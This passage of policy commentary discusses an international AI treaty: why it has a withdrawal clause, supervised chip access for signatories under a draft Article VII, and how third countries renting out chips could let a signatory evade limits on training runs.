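The withdrawal clause exists mainly because of countries outside the treaty. Finke assumes that the NATO members and China have signed, and imagines one of these outside countries acquiring enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. If no such country existed, he would leave the clause out, because governments have disputed withdrawals from other treaties. For example, North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still do not accept that it left.

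The United States and China could do a lot to prevent this by denying advanced chips to countries that refuse inspections. *Article VII* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would reward countries that join by letting them keep using AI chips under supervision, much as countries without nuclear weapons may use nuclear materials if the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect them. In Plan A, other countries also get data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth from AI, but little say over the rules.

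Third countries could also help a signatory cheat by renting out chips, as some have already done for Chinese companies. If the agreement covered only American and Chinese territory, either government could move a forbidden training run abroad, so inspectors would need access to large data centres in countries that hadn't signed it.
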